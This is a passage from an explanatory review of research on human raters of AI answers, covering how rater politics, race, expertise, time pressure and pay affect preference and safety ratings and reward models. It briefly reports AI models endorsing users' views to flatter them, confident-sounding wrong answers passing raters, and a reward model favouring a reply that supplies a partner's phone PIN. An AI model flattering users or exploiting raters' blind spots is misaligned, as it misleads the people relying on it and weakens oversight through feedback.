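The first study by Sap and colleagues used five posts with swearing (such as a complaint that the writer's mosquito bites "fucking hurt"), five in African American English, and five with prejudice against Black people (such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"). Raters scored each post and filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including traditional values, concern about hate speech, and racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists.

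Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37) but the swearing as more offensive (0.17). A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Raters with more traditional values showed the same pattern, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.25. So a mostly liberal pool of raters would rate swearing as less offensive, and prejudice as more offensive, than a mostly conservative pool would.

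Raters' race predicted their scores much less well than their racist beliefs did. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 and White raters 3.59. The correlation between racist beliefs and the same scores was −0.51. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in raters' average scores, and race for about 1%. If half of the raters had been Black, instead of 13%, a gap of the same relative size would still account for only about 2%. A company could therefore balance its pool by race and still have raters who mostly share one attitude to racism.

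Sap and colleagues found no clear difference between White and Black raters in how offensive they considered posts in African American English, though they had expected White raters to find them more offensive. In their second study, where six people rated each post, conservative raters rated such posts as more offensive and more racist, but many of those posts also contained swearing or slurs.

### Preferences between whole answers

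Flagging a racist post differs from choosing between two acceptable answers. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues paid English-speaking crowdworkers to chat with AI models. Each person was meant to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the person's opening message, and the same person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

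People's backgrounds affected what they asked. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from other regions. About 11% of the links tested between traits and topics were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Raters who write their own requests can therefore miss a fault because none of them asks the question that would expose it.

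The popularity of models also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking of the 21 models, Mistral 7B was seven places higher among African raters, Llama 7B seven places lower among Asian raters, and PaLM 2 four places lower among Americans. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the order of the top models changed a lot when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 raters at random. People in different regions also asked different questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave identical answers scores 15 to 90 points apart.

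Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew 100 people from the US sample, found the model that this group rated highest on average, and calculated how well it suited other Americans. When all 100 were White, the chosen model tended to suit the US sample better, on average, than when the 100 were representative, but it suited non-White people worse. Judged only by the overall average, the all-White group would have seemed the better choice.

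Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of getting the top score when it appeared among the opening answers, so no choice of raters would have selected a model that most people preferred. The experiment also tested only the choice between finished models, so it doesn't show what training on each group's ratings would have done.

### When the preferred answer isn't on offer

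Zhang and colleagues ran a survey of 15,000 people alongside their dataset, with nationally representative samples from the five countries. They wrote 60 everyday requests and showed each person 20 of them. Each request came with a default answer from Meta's Llama model and three other answers, which expressed one value, its opposite and a balance between them. Most requests concerned two contrasts from research on world values: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus economic or physical security.

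In every country, people's average scores clustered around the middle, but substantial numbers leaned towards each combination of values. Knowing that a rater is Brazilian or French therefore does little to predict which answers that person will prefer. The 21 language models in the comparison varied much less. When they wrote in English, almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

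This makes some preferences impossible to record. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious rater can only choose among them. The data will look as if nobody wanted a religious reply, no matter how many religious raters the company hired.

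Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. When a model generated four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They then trained models to favour each of the values, with another AI model choosing the preferred answers. With independently generated answers, the trained models expressed the target value more than the original model did only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. With the varied sets, this rose to about 70–90% for the methods that adjusted the model itself. The same AI judge chose the answers in both cases, so the improvement came from the greater variety of answers.

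The researchers therefore asked for varied answers to the opening requests in Community Alignment itself. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 requests. The findings about differences between people come from the separate survey, but other researchers can use the dataset to check them on a wider range of conversations.

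### Reward models and African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, looked for group differences in reward models, one step after the human ratings. They tested 17 reward models on African American Language, which Sap and colleagues call African American English.

The study used 1,843 requests from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each request comes with a better and a worse answer, and the reward model should score the better one higher. Software rewrote the texts using rules drawn from African American Language, such as leaving out "is" in certain places and changing some spellings to match pronunciation. On the rewritten texts, the 17 reward models picked the better answer about four percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

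One request was for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. One of the reward models gave the higher score to a refusal in the original version, but to an answer that supplied a PIN in the rewritten version ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"). In another case, a user wanted help with blood test results. With the original answers, a reward model gave the higher score to advice to see a doctor, but with the rewritten ones, to an enthusiastic offer to interpret the results.

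Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 reward models scored the original answers higher than the rewritten ones, even in reply to a request in African American Language. Results were mixed for text produced by people. Across 2,365 pairs of social media posts and transcribed speech, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two scored neither clearly higher. The human texts didn't suit the test well because they weren't answers to anything. The rewritten answers may not have suited it well either, since speakers of the dialect had rated the output of one of the rewriting tools at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

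The study shows that many reward models judge answers less reliably when software has rewritten them in this way. It can't show that the raters disliked the dialect. Little public information exists about who rated the answers that trained these reward models, and some answers in RewardBench were labeled "better" because a stronger model wrote them, without anyone comparing the two answers. The researchers also assume that the better answer stays better after rewriting.

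The reward models' unfamiliarity with the dialect could explain the drop, even if raters had no prejudice. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets they examined, so the models may have had too few examples to learn from. The text used in earlier training may also contribute. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four language models with human raters of harmful content and found that the models consistently diverged from raters in Sub-Saharan Africa. They suspect the cause is the text from which the models first learned language. To isolate the effect of raters, researchers would have to train reward models that differ only in who supplied the ratings.

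In an earlier study, Sap and colleagues tested Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector, on anti-Black posts. Its scores correlated more closely with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Here too, even a significant difference would not have shown that people with racist beliefs supplied the detector's training data.

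Replying to African American Language in mainstream English isn't necessarily a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used standard English more trustworthy and better suited to its role than one that used the dialect.

### How much does background explain?

Demographic effects often shrink once researchers account for differences between individual raters and items, usually with a multilevel model. The model includes a baseline for how strict each rater is and another for how bad each item seems to raters in general. Without those baselines, one strict Black rater's judgments of 350 conversations would count as 350 separate pieces of evidence about Black raters.

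Homan and colleagues applied this method to both parts of DICES, with 252 raters. The raters' baselines alone accounted for 58.8% of the variation in the safety ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. A rater's baseline already includes whatever their background contributes, so adding background as a separate factor mostly reassigns variation that the baselines had accounted for. The small rise therefore doesn't show that background has little effect. Background and phase without the baselines accounted for 28%, but this overstates the effect of background because the last phase contained more harmful conversations.

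Race on its own had no clear effect on the DICES ratings, but its effect depended on gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters differed by only 11 points. However, there were only ten Indigenous raters. The paper's findings on age also conflict. In one place older raters give fewer "safe" ratings, but in another younger raters find more conversations unsafe.

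In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) make the most detailed case against simple demographic explanations. They analysed four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful language. In two of them, with 262 and 1,385 raters, no rater trait had a clear effect on its own. Earlier researchers had found such effects in the smaller dataset. Maurer and colleagues suggest these may have disappeared because the new analysis used a separate baseline for each rater.

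Some traits did matter in combination with others, or for certain kinds of text. Hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. In the hate speech data, older raters gave lower scores than younger raters among conservatives, but higher scores among liberals. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite effects and could show no effect.

Maurer and colleagues also checked whether such findings hold for new raters. They split the 4,309 raters of a third dataset into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. For example, Egyptian raters responded distinctively to abusive words in one half, but not clearly in the other. Some published differences between groups may therefore be specific to the people who happened to take part. But the statistical method pushes small or uncertain effects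 towards zero, so an effect the analysis doesn't detect may still exist.

Other datasets point to modest effects. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in how people labelled them for sexism. The other 8% combined the effect of raters' demographics with all unexplained variation. For posts about US elections, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found mostly weak links between raters' traits and their labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between ideology and the label "conspiracy" was 0.06. The strongest link, between ideology and "speculation", was 0.27.

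In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tested whether six traits predict the personal scoring habits of people in PRISM. Only gender had a clear effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how high or low people's scores tended to be. Raj concludes that adjusting for demographic groups can't replace adjusting for each person. But such habits cancel out when a person compares two answers, so this result is little evidence of whether groups favour different answers.

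A group can also rate very differently from the rest even when group membership explains little of the total variation in ratings. In the sexism data, being from Africa multiplied the odds that a rater would call a tweet sexist by 0.06, which would lower a 50% chance to about 6%. But if most tweets are obviously sexist or obviously harmless, differences between tweets will still account for most of the variation.

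In the conversation about the lynching tree, race accounts for about 11% of the variation in whether White and Black raters called the reply unsafe, and the rest is disagreement within each group. Two White raters picked at random would disagree 48% of the time, two Black raters 44% of the time, and one of each 55% of the time. Race is therefore a poor guide to any one person's verdict, even though most Black raters called the reply unsafe and most White raters didn't. Training on each group's majority verdict could still give opposite results.

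Two groups of raters can be equally strict on average but object to different things. Suppose half of a pool flags 80% of posts that mock religion and 20% of posts with swearing, while the other half does the reverse. If both kinds of post are equally common, each half flags 50% of the posts overall, so a comparison of their average strictness finds no difference. The combined pool also flags each kind 50% of the time, although either half alone would penalise one kind heavily and mostly ignore the other. The findings on politics from Sap and colleagues show a milder form of this pattern.

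### Different values, different readings, different knowledge

Two raters may disagree because they want different things, because they understand the question differently, or because one knows something the other doesn't. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the ratings look the same in all three cases.

In the example about loss, the disagreement is about values. A religious rater and a secular one may understand both replies and still choose differently. More information wouldn't settle the matter, so someone has to decide whose preference counts or let users choose. The survey for PRISM suggests that people disagree much more about some qualities than others. Kirk and colleagues found that respondents gave factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, and ratings varied widely.

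Nearly everyone wants answers to be helpful, but raters may mean different things by "helpful". One rater might want a reply to the person with the blood test to explain the numbers, while another might want it to send the person to a doctor. Kirk and colleagues deliberately didn't define a good answer, so their scores reflect differences both in raters' tastes and in how they interpreted "good".

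The wording of a rating question can affect how much rater groups differ, even when the raters and posts stay the same. Sap and colleagues found that Black raters scored the anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than White raters did, but there was no clear difference in how racist the two groups found them. This only suggests an effect of wording, because the study didn't test whether the two gaps differed.

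Professional reviewers may also define "unsafe" differently from the crowd. Aroyo and colleagues had safety experts judge the 350 conversations in the smaller DICES set. In 30% of them, the expert verdict was "unsafe" while the crowd's majority verdict was "safe". The reverse happened in only 4%. The experts' job includes writing the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied a stricter definition or noticed problems that others missed. If the definition was the cause, clearer instructions could close much of the gap without changing the raters.

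The effect of raters' knowledge is harder to separate from other differences between them. A rater who has never heard of lynching might see only a friendly reply about a tree. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters reacted more strongly because of generations of racial violence, but the ratings don't show whether the other raters missed the reference or recognised it and minded less. Raters in DICES also reported whether a conversation was on a familiar topic, but this is a weak check because people don't always know when they have missed a reference.

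Written reasons help more. In Community Alignment, raters explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. One rater praised an answer for recognising that children develop at their own pace. An explanation can show that a rater chose the vinegar answer for its numbered steps and didn't mention the gas. Balancing the pool by age, gender and ethnicity would help with that error only if knowledge of household chemicals varied with those traits.

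## Tests of raters on known errors: expertise, time and persuasive style

To count how often raters miss a fault, researchers need answers whose faults they already know. They can plant an error, use questions with an answer key, or have specialists check the answers first. But the answer key may itself be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a review in which five engineers checked each task in a set of programming test tasks. The engineers' most common verdict was never "not broken" for a task that an AI review had flagged as faulty.

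Raters miss errors for different reasons. In the bathroom example, one rater may never have heard of chlorine gas. Another could have found the warning online but had only two minutes for the comparison. A third may vaguely remember a rule about bleach but trust the answer because it sounds confident and has numbered steps. A chemist would know about the gas but might be just as rushed when checking an unfamiliar claim.

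### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. Five language models of the time summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative, to sound cautious, or to use simpler or more complex language. Some answers had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked 1,500 answers for factual errors and six other faults, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

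| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more confident in tone, the crowdworkers marked fewer errors and the researchers found more. The crowdworkers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative ones.

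Hosking and colleagues' figures come from small samples. With 300 answers spread over five styles, 24.6% is about 14 answers and 12.5% about six. They also acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. They combined several crowdworkers' judgments of each answer, mostly by majority, so an error that only one person noticed would usually not count.

The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but a typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of fault in two answers. That estimate is based on their pay of 60 pence per pair of answers, which came to a median of over £13 an hour. The short time may explain why they found so few errors overall. It could also explain part of the effect of tone, because the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to check.

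An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence how they judge the details. In some pairs, one of the answers had been written for a different request. Crowdworkers gave that answer the lower rating more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it for factual errors more often, although a statement can be true even if it doesn't address the request.

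Noticing an error is also different from penalising it. A separate group of crowdworkers in that experiment scored the answers' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Overall scores from people who had just checked the answers for errors reflected those errors more closely, so a checklist can change which faults raters penalise.

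Confidence and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 in the experiment on tone. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more confident than other models with similar quality scores. But it also differed from them in other ways, so this is weak evidence that RLHF was the cause. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues later tested the effect of RLHF more directly by comparing evaluators' mistakes before and after training.

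### Programmers and code reviewers

Running the code in an answer doesn't always reveal its errors. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 programmers to compare answers from the free version of ChatGPT with answers that people had written on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The 12 rated 56 pairs. All of them tested some of the code, and seven also searched the web and read documentation. They still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained errors.

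Seven of the programmers attributed their misses to ChatGPT's clear and thorough explanations, and six to their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between expertise in a topic and missing errors, but a study of only 12 people could easily have failed to detect one. The programmers often missed errors when checking meant setting up the code in a full development environment or reading long documentation. Style and lack of time probably combined to cause these misses, because a polished answer gives people less reason to spend time checking it.

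The closest test of a working rater pool is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which used contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. Some contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded them. Others then reviewed the code. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience programming in Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise answers.

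McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons. The most important is that the contractors made fewer comments than the AI critics. The second is that the contractors lacked some relevant knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. The third is that the bugs were harder to find than usual, because the contractors were asked to pick ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. The test therefore can't show what share of ordinary bugs contractors like these miss.

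CriticGPT's help made the reviews more thorough. People with this help gave better assessments than people without it in 60% of cases, according to an OpenAI figure reported by the technology news site The Decoder. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that weren't there. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that people working with CriticGPT made fewer such false reports than CriticGPT alone, though McAleese and colleagues found that they made more than people working without it.

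McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

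The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a persuasive critique may have convinced some contractors of a fault that didn't exist. But if most of the critiques were right, contractors from the same pool were missing many of the same faults, and adding more raters can't average out errors they share.

One advantage of planted bugs is that somebody knows about all of them. A test that uses natural bugs can't count the ones that everyone missed. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in an article about an automated code reviewer, which it tested on problems that people had already identified.

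These results all come from old models. OpenAI expected the problem to change as models improved. The Decoder quotes the company as writing that "ChatGPT becomes more accurate and its mistakes become more subtle". For example, if an old model got 50 of 100 answers wrong and raters missed 40% of the errors, they would accept 20 wrong answers. If a new model got only five wrong but raters missed 80% of them, they would accept four. The new model would be much better, but the ratings would do less to correct its remaining errors.

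### Lay raters and specialists in health

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from an online health service. Four doctors judged 56% of its answers to be of high accuracy and 44% of low accuracy. Three hundred lay people then took part in experiments that compared some of these answers with doctors' replies from the same service. On average, they rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the doctors' replies, and the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors' replies. They also said they were likely to follow the low-accuracy advice.

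One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Readers without medical knowledge would find it hard to tell which reply is right, and the AI's caution may even make its answer seem more responsible.

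The "low accuracy" answers included some that most of the doctors had marked only as "maybe" accurate, so not all of them were dangerously wrong. The doctors' replies from the health service were also sometimes terse or garbled, so they weren't hard to match. More recent evidence on accuracy is more favorable. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that the AI answers in its studies generally contained no major harmful errors, though some were inaccurate.

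*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examines a fault that is harder to recognise than a false statement. The paper calls it endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's view of what happened or who is to blame. If someone complains that their selfish sister forgot their birthday, a reply can say that this must have hurt without agreeing that the sister is selfish. The researchers took about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. They had GPT-5.6, a current model, reply to each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

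The "friend" endorsed users' views more often than the model did without instructions, and the "therapist" did so less often. When two clinically trained raters both saw endorsement in a reply, a majority of lay raters saw it only 60% of the time. These were presumably the clearer cases, since both trained raters agreed. The lay majority was better at recognising replies with no endorsement, and did so 86% of the time.

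Lay raters found the replies from the "friend" and the "therapist" about equally helpful and desirable. They had noticed endorsement in most of the cases where the trained raters agreed on it, so missing it can't fully explain the similar ratings. Some of them probably didn't mind it, or liked it enough to make up for other differences between the replies. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since the sister may be selfish. Chi and colleagues argue that endorsement could make conflicts worse, but they didn't test this.

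*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a similar difference in how experts and crowdworkers read supportive messages. In 48% of the conversations where experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. A single unusual crowdworker is enough for a conversation to count towards that 48%. In another dataset, though, crowdworkers saw a strong attempt to communicate an understanding of the person's situation in 50% of conversations, and experts in only 20%.

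### When experts and lay readers prefer different writing

Creative writing has no answer key, but it gives the clearest example of experts and lay people having opposite preferences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, recruited 28 writers, almost all graduates or students of master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three language models from 2024 wrote short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Each comparison paired a human passage with an AI passage on the same content. Three of the writers and five of 131 lay readers judged each pair without knowing where the passages came from, and no writer judged their own work. The researchers took each group's majority verdict.

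The language models first worked from the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on each author's books.

| Comparison | Experts chose the human passage | Lay readers chose the human passage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, better writing (150 pairs) | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Prompted AI, closer to the author's style (150 pairs) | 72.0% | 52.7% |
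| Fine-tuned AI, better writing (90 pairs) | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closer to the author's style (90 pairs) | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Experts strongly preferred the quality of the human passages to that of the prompted AI's, while lay readers slightly preferred the AI's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the human passages led by about 1.6 points among experts, and the AI's led by about 0.2 among lay readers, which is small enough to be chance. Lay readers also agreed with each other only a little more than chance (a kappa of 0.07 to 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the experts' kappa was 0.41 to 0.67. The lay readers may therefore have had no shared preference.

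The two groups also gave different reasons for their choices. Lay readers often praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images, and they quoted the text more often. A model trained on the lay readers' choices might learn to write clearly but lose the features that make an author distinctive.

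Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference, and they now chose the AI's writing 62% of the time. Lay readers chose it 69% of the time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrases that had put the experts off. In one example from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), all three expert readers chose the AI's imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte.

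The fine-tuned passages may have been better, so this isn't necessarily a failure of expertise. But after learning the results, one of the writers said they had looked mainly for readability and worried that they had chosen the easier text over the more original one. Experts can use the same shortcut as lay readers, particularly when the obvious signs of bad writing are missing.

### What hiring experts would fix

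Experts help most when other raters lack the necessary knowledge. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists reviewed AI answers to scholarly questions, and all ten identified some kind of incorrect answer. Several noticed that the model had confused technical concepts, and five worried that plausible but false statements would mislead non-experts. No lay group reviewed the answers, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors other raters would have caught.

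Raters' expertise has to match the fault they are meant to catch. OpenAI's contractors knew Python, but not always the library they were reviewing. Developers also need a reliable way to identify experts. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Among native English speakers on the crowdwork platform Prolific, those who said they had expertise in the English language got 68.5% right, and those who didn't got 69.0%. Local students with relevant expertise, for whom English was a second language, got 80.8%. The study suggests that Prolific's description of the expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics. The students may also have been more careful than the crowdworkers, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

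Hiring experts helps less when raters lack time or source material. A pharmacist may recognise a wrong dose immediately, which saves time. But even a specialist in the subject has to read a long report to check a summary of it. Expertise doesn't help with the hidden error messages in the example from Lang and colleagues either.

Researchers often can't tell whether a rater lacked knowledge or time. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) asked 468 crowdworkers to assess how well 900 AI answers supported people's control over their own decisions. The crowdworkers agreed only weakly with each other (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers examined disagreements between the crowdworkers and an AI judge, they tended to agree with the AI judge. They suggest that the crowdworkers may have known too little or spent too little time. Separating these explanations would require an experiment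 that varies the time both experts and lay raters get to rate the same answers.

Expertise only partly protects people from persuasive style. The writers resisted the prompted AI's polished prose, but programmers accepted wrong code because it was explained well. Presentation can also affect doctors. Shekar and colleagues found that medical experts rated AI answers higher when they didn't know where the answers came from.

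### When experts disagree

Raters can agree on which answer is better but disagree about what is wrong with it, and preference data would not record that disagreement. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared 70 pairs of answers to questions about medicines, with one answer in each pair written by a doctor and the other by a chatbot. All three preferred the doctor's answer at least 97% of the time, but the beginner found false information in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33%, and the expert in 56%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.94 on which answer they preferred and 0.49 on which answers contained false information.

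The number of errors counted can also depend on how researchers combine the experts' opinions. In *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, paediatricians and specialists in children's lung disease rated answers about coughs in children. They generally found the answers trustworthy, yet every answer drew an objection from at least one doctor. If one objection is enough to count an answer as faulty, they all were, while a majority vote could pass many of them. The researchers didn't ask the doctors to explain their objections, so the study can't show which objections were right.

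Disagreement is even greater when nobody knows the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

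Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time overall, so discussion alone didn't bring the two pairs closer together. Agreement after the discussions was 68% for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, but this figure comes from only 65 comparisons.

A simple model shows what such figures could say about accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree if they are both right or both wrong, so

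agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% would then mean that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% would mean 80%. But if researchers share a mistaken belief about which methods work, they will agree more often without being more accurate.

For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The test measures how often a model shares experts' clearest preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposed projects to see which were worth doing.

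On the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Some researchers also judged proposals outside their own specialities.

Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons for disagreement that came up in the discussions. In 17% of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal, which might not have happened with more time. In 9%, a researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work that someone specializing more closely in the topic might have known. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and some of these could be settled only by doing the research. In 21%, the researchers weighed a project's importance, novelty and chances of success differently, which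 more knowledge wouldn't necessarily resolve.

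## Reports from annotation work and checks of rater consistency

Researchers chose the conditions for the experiments with known errors. In commercial rating, developers and vendors set raters' pay, time limits and quality standards, and they rarely publish the details. Outsiders learn about these conditions mostly from workers willing to talk, who may have more complaints than those who stay quiet.

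### Pay, time limits and the threat of removal

If each comparison pays $4, a rater who finishes one in eight minutes earns $30 an hour, while one who takes 20 minutes to look up every claim earns $12. Unless a reviewer catches what the faster rater missed, the careful rater just earns less. Survey researchers use "satisficing" to mean giving an answer that is just good enough to finish a task. A rater who satisfices on the two bathroom answers might notice the numbered steps and friendly tone, which take seconds to see, and never look up what happens when bleach is mixed with vinegar.

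*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the US, 15 of whom also gave interviews. AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, ran the survey between April and July 2025. They shared it on social media and through workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to respond. The results cover search raters and internet safety evaluators as well as people who compare chatbot answers.

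More than half of the respondents whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short for accurate work. Eighty-seven percent of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, and some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. These conditions give raters a reason to guess what a reviewer will accept, even if they believe something else, but the survey didn't measure whether this changed their ratings.

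Krista Pawloski, who finds work through Amazon's crowd platform MTurk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that platforms explain little about suspensions in order to stop scammers. This may well work, but honest raters also can't tell which of their habits could get them suspended.

Raters paid by the hour don't directly lose pay when they take time to check an answer, but supervisors can still count their tasks. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a newspaper report by Varsha Bansal on GlobalLogic, a company that supplies raters to Google and pays them wages starting at $16 an hour. Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees, but doesn't explain how she found them. One said that her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, for answers of around 500 words each. Reading two such answers takes about four minutes, which leaves eleven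 to check the claims in both and record a verdict. Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said her supervisors first told her to put quality before quantity, but within months wanted her to "just get the numbers done".

Until December 2024, raters working on Google's Gemini could skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge, including medical ones. Google then told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. A rater who knows nothing about lung surgery now still rates an answer about it, perhaps based mostly on how well it reads. If the note doesn't stay with the rating, it can't be used in training a reward model.

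Google asked raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, to do even less checking in some cases. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, Google's guidelines told them to use what they already knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One example in the training documents concerned doses of the blood pressure drug lisinopril. A rater might have followed the instructions and still missed a wrong dose there.

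When GlobalLogic raters disagreed, they met to settle the difference. One worker said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist whom Bansal quotes, says that discussion can improve accuracy but that people who are more motivated or have more cultural capital may sway the result. If a confident rater talks a quieter one out of objecting to the vinegar, their recorded ratings will agree.

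Google told Bansal that these ratings help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the pressure on raters than of what Google used to train Gemini. Such measurements can still influence which version of a model a company releases.

Insecure work can also leave raters tired. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, covers people who work for the data vendor Mercor. Most of them asked for false names because they feared retaliation. One, called Katya in the feature, had spent two days writing model answers and marking criteria when the project stopped without warning. A few days later, on a Sunday evening, Mercor offered her a job evaluating chatbot conversations, with a training session 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted because she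 had just lost a project, and she worked until she had to sleep.

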